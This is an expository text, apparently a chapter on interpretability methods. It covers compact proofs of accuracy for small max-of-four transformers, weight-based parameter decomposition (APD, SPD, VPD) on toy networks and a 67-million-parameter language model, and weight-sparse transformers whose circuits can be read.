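The learning coefficient measures a network's complexity whether or not anyone understands the network. *Compact proofs* measure how much an explanation simplifies proving that the network works. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

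The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. So for the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share the rest.

A proof is a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, plus a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, but must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. This amounts to an ablation with the replacement values that would lower accuracy the most.

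| What the proof uses | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| The separate paths for attending, copying and passing the last number straight through | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for bounding sums more tightly | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

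The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a model that gets the relevant ones right must also get the others right.

A good explanation should give a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that explanations more faithful to the model give closer guarantees. Several of their proofs treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally closer for models in which this was more nearly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, and point out that it works for explanations from any source. It could therefore help in choosing between explanations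 that agree on every output.

A good explanation can still give a weak guarantee. The last two rows of the table rest on much the same account of the mechanism, yet one technique for handling sums doubles the guarantee. Small errors can weaken a guarantee even more. In the matrix that determines attention, the main direction is about 600 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the other directions adds little error. But that matrix is the product of four other matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the proof guaranteed practically nothing, although the actual error was tiny.

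This would presumably be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why small errors don't build up, in which case no short proof could show that they don't. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine, as in the heuristic arguments that the Alignment Research Center studies, rather than assuming the worst case. This would give an estimate of the model's accuracy rather than a guarantee.

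## Splitting the weights into components

Unlike learning coefficients and compact proofs, *parameter decomposition* tries to divide a network into subprocesses by writing its weights as a sum of simpler parts.

Most circuit methods start from activations, which exist only for prompts that someone has run. The weights are the same for every prompt and, together with the architecture, determine what the network does on any input. The interpretability company Goodfire, which develops methods for splitting weights into components, compares the weights to source code.

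Unlike source code, weights have no obvious divisions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that a neuron-by-neuron description is accurate but needlessly long. They imagine a network that uses neurons scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. If a separate part of the weights stores this fact, removing that part should change the output only on prompts that use the fact.

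### Parts that add up to the weights

In Braun and colleagues' method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), each part is a complete set of weights for the whole network, although many of them may be zero. Training adjusts the parts to meet three requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it has nothing to do with the share of performance that a circuit keeps.
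- The network needs few parts on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, keeps a fixed number of the most influential ones, and penalises any difference between their combined output and the original.
- Each part is simple. A penalty favours parts that involve few layers and have low *rank*. A rank-one matrix has the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$. It reads one direction $\mathbf{v}$ in its input and writes one direction $\mathbf{u}$, because $(\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top)\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$.

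A matrix small enough to split by hand shows what these requirements do. Suppose its first input is 1 when the answer to a sum lies between 150 and 180, and its second is 1 when the answer ends in 8. Otherwise they are 0. Its three outputs add to the logits of 157, 158 and 198:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{P_1} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{P_2}$$

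$P_1$ is the range rule and adds 2 to the logits of 157 and 158. $P_2$ is the last-digit rule and adds 3 to the logits of 158 and 198.

| Input | Output of $W$ | Output of $P_1$ | Output of $P_2$ | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): in the range | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | $P_1$ |
| (0, 1): ends in 8 | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 3) | $P_2$ |
| (1, 1): both | (2, 5, 3) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 3) | Both |
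| (0, 0): neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | Neither |

Other splits also add up to $W$. If $W$ is left whole, no input needs more than one part, but that part has rank two and contains both rules. Splitting $W$ by rows gives three rank-one parts, one for each number. The row for 158 then matters whenever either rule applies, so the input (1, 0) needs two parts instead of one, and (1, 1) needs three.

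The best split also depends on the data. If every training input were (1, 1), the following split would be better than the two rules:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2.5&2.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-0.5&0.5\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the first part gives the whole output and the second gives nothing. The choice of parts depends on which prompts a researcher runs, even though the weights don't.

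### Removing random amounts

APD uses a lot of memory because each part is as large as the original network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller parts. In its method, SPD, each part is a rank-one matrix within a single weight matrix, so it can be stored as two vectors. A weight matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. If a mechanism spans several ranks or layers, researchers have to group its parts afterwards.

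SPD also drops the gradients and the fixed number of active parts. Instead, it trains a small network for each part to predict its *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ on input $x$. An importance of 0 means that one can remove any amount of the part without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that all of it has to stay. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c$$

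where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example above, on the input (1, 0), $P_1$ always has a mask of 1, while $P_2$ can have any mask. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{masked}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

The first term penalises parts that don't add up to the original weights. The second penalises changes in the output when every layer has masked parts, and the third does the same with masked parts in one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term pushes the importances towards 0. Without it, the importance networks could assign high importance to every part.

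Removing parts by random amounts keeps a split from seeming to need fewer parts than it does. Call the first matrix in the second split $A$, and suppose $W$ is split into four parts, $P_1$, $P_2$, $A$ and $-A$. They add up to $W$, and on (1, 1) $A$ alone gives the right output, so only one part seems necessary instead of two. If training always removed all the other parts together, this split would pass. But a random mask might leave half of $P_1$ in place and remove $P_2$ and $-A$, which gives (3, 6, 3) instead of (2, 5, 3). The penalty for wrong outputs then makes the four-part split a poor solution.

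### Networks with known answers

Both teams tested their methods on tiny networks for which they had a good idea of the right decomposition. One network compresses five numbers, most of them usually zero, into a layer that holds only two, then reconstructs them. Another computes 100 functions of the form $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ with only 50 neurons, so each neuron must contribute to several functions.

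| Network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five inputs through two dimensions | One per input | Right directions, about 11% too small | Right directions, sizes within 1% |
| The same, with an identity matrix in the middle | Two more, both needed on every input | Failed | Recovered |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons | One per function in the input matrix | Recovered, but some parts also served a second function | Recovered |
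| The same, with the neurons in two layers | One per function, across both layers | Recovered, with more mixed parts | Recovered, though slightly too large |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | One per function, across all layers | Struggled | Recovered |

The successes depended on the settings. APD requires a rough estimate of how many parts are active at once, which nobody would have for a real model. Even with one, it was brittle on the five-input network and worked only after an adjustment that did not help elsewhere. SPD works with a wider range of settings but still needs a suitable $\beta_3$. If $\beta_3$ is too low, several parts respond to the same input. If it is too high, the importances fall well below 1 and the masked network no longer reproduces the output. SPD's results on the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random starting point.

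The "known" answers were not entirely certain. For the 50-neuron network, Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure whether the MLP's output matrix should have one part per function or count as a single mechanism. APD had split the matrix into 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that almost always act together, which in effect leaves the matrix undivided. They think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active parts. Their case is reasonable, since SPD also reproduces the neurons' contributions more closely, but they had no independent answer for this matrix to check SPD against.

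### A language model with 67 million parameters

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from toy models to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It decomposes all the model's weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its version of the method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), adds a search for the masks that damage the output most. It also penalises parts that matter on many inputs, to stop one part from combining unrelated functions.

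VPD could use up to 38,912 parts but ended up with about 10,000, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. To show how much of the model these parts reproduce, the team compared their prediction loss with the original model's loss earlier in its training:

| What runs | Loss | Share of the original's training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
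| Important parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

On this measure, the gap of 0.23 between the first and last rows is equivalent to losing 88% of the training. The decomposition also performs badly when masks are deliberately chosen to be harmful. After 20 steps of searching for such masks, the divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an extensive search can exploit tiny interactions that would hardly ever matter.

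VPD does better than transcoders on feature splitting, the tendency of a larger transcoder to break a broad feature into narrower ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature per training example. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion, but VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts across an eightfold range of capacity. This count uses a different definition of "in use" from the one behind the 10,000. VPD also needed fewer active parts for the same loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, although this clear lead disappeared when all the methods trained on the same objective.

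A part can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token, so a search over heads would probably label it a "previous token head". VPD found one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights that together produce this behaviour in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts made little difference.

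### Six parts or 150

For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of the model's parts sufficient for this prediction. Six parts were enough when everything else was removed completely, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. The six form two paths. One carries gender information from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The same six parts also work for "The lady lost".

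This would usually count as a successful circuit. But when the team searched for harmful partial removals of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set selected to withstand such removals contained 150 parts, and the probability still fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The six-part set supports the right answer but omits the parts that support other answers and the parts that counteract those. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because most searches test only complete removal.

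Whether the six parts or the 150 are the better explanation depends on what the explanation is for. The six describe the main route to "her" and are much easier to understand, but they are a poor guide to what happens when someone edits other parts of the model. They fail the test with worst-case masks, but those masks put the model in states that prompts may never produce, so the failure doesn't prove that the shorter explanation would fail on ordinary text.

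The team also tried changing the output of a part that matters on the first character of emoticons, so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects. The team had also picked this task because the model has parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

### Larger models

In a LessWrong post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". This claim is a forecast, and the 67-million-parameter model is less than a hundredth the size of Llama3-8B. One commenter doubts that transformers are sparse enough for this kind of explanation, but wouldn't be surprised if it worked for small ones.

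### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few places.

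They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything else fixed at its average. Each circuit's nodes are single neurons or single channels, and its edges are individual weights. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same overall loss. When they removed only a task's circuit from the network, performance on that task became much worse.

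The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues explain every step, which is rare for a circuit in a language model.

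Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}$$

Two opening brackets among 20 tokens therefore give the same signal as one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close two when it should close one. Both predictions were correct for the complete model as well as the circuit.

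These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect ever to train a frontier model this way.

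This approach explains a new model, but people want to understand the ones they already use. Gao and colleagues mainly address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then change one interpretable channel in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line worked less well.

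This is some evidence that the two models represent the same information, but a bridge could translate between models that use it differently. The bracket example is more persuasive evidence that they use it in the same way, because dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they average too. Gao and colleagues also hope to train bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

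*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers one by one, which isn't true of dense models.

### Whether the parts are heuristics

A part found by these methods looks rather like a heuristic. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes it by the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and a function that determines when it matters. At token $t$, the part contributes

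$$g_{t,c}(X)\,(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

where $X$ contains the inputs to that weight matrix at every token. If $g$ responds to a simple pattern and $\mathbf{u}_c$ raises a few logits, this is a heuristic in the usual sense, without being tied to one neuron.

But $g$ is separate from the language model. In VPD it is a transformer that reads the language model's activations from all layers, so a part with one simple read direction and one simple write direction might matter under very complicated conditions. Some parts also don't respond to any particular pattern. The query and key parts behind previous-token attention matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and the two parts of the identity matrix in the toy network can be interpreted only together. Other parts apparently do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether $\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x}_t$ is positive or negative.

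The term "circuit" fits the sparse models better than it fits VPD's graphs. In a sparse model, the edges are trained weights, as in the early work on vision, and the circuit can run by itself. VPD's graphs are attribution graphs for single prompts, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the output from such a graph without the original model. The graphs do overlap, though, and 95 of the 150 parts for "The princess lost" also appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost".

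Since the parts add up to the weights, running all of them on a new input trivially gives the right prediction. A decomposition is informative only if it also identifies which parts can be ignored, and the method learns this from the training data. In the toy matrix trained only on (1, 1), the second part never matters. But on the new input (1, 0), the first part alone gives (1, 2.5, 1.5), and the correct output of (2, 2, 0) requires both. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter says the method should in theory be able to separate two circuits unless the model nearly always uses both, but doesn't know whether it would succeed in practice.

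A decomposition that withstands harmful masks should work better on new inputs, because withstanding them stops it from becoming a lookup table with one part per training example. It should also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for a prompt about a princess and another for a prompt about brackets, the two sets together should still handle both prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that their decomposition is robust enough for this.

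Gao and colleagues predicted the failure on long lists because they had worked out that the circuit calculates an average, and they could see how the average would change as the text grows. They could not have predicted it from a list of important parts alone, even a robust one. The corresponding step for VPD's parts is to describe how they interact inside MLP neurons, where the effect of one part can depend on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this.
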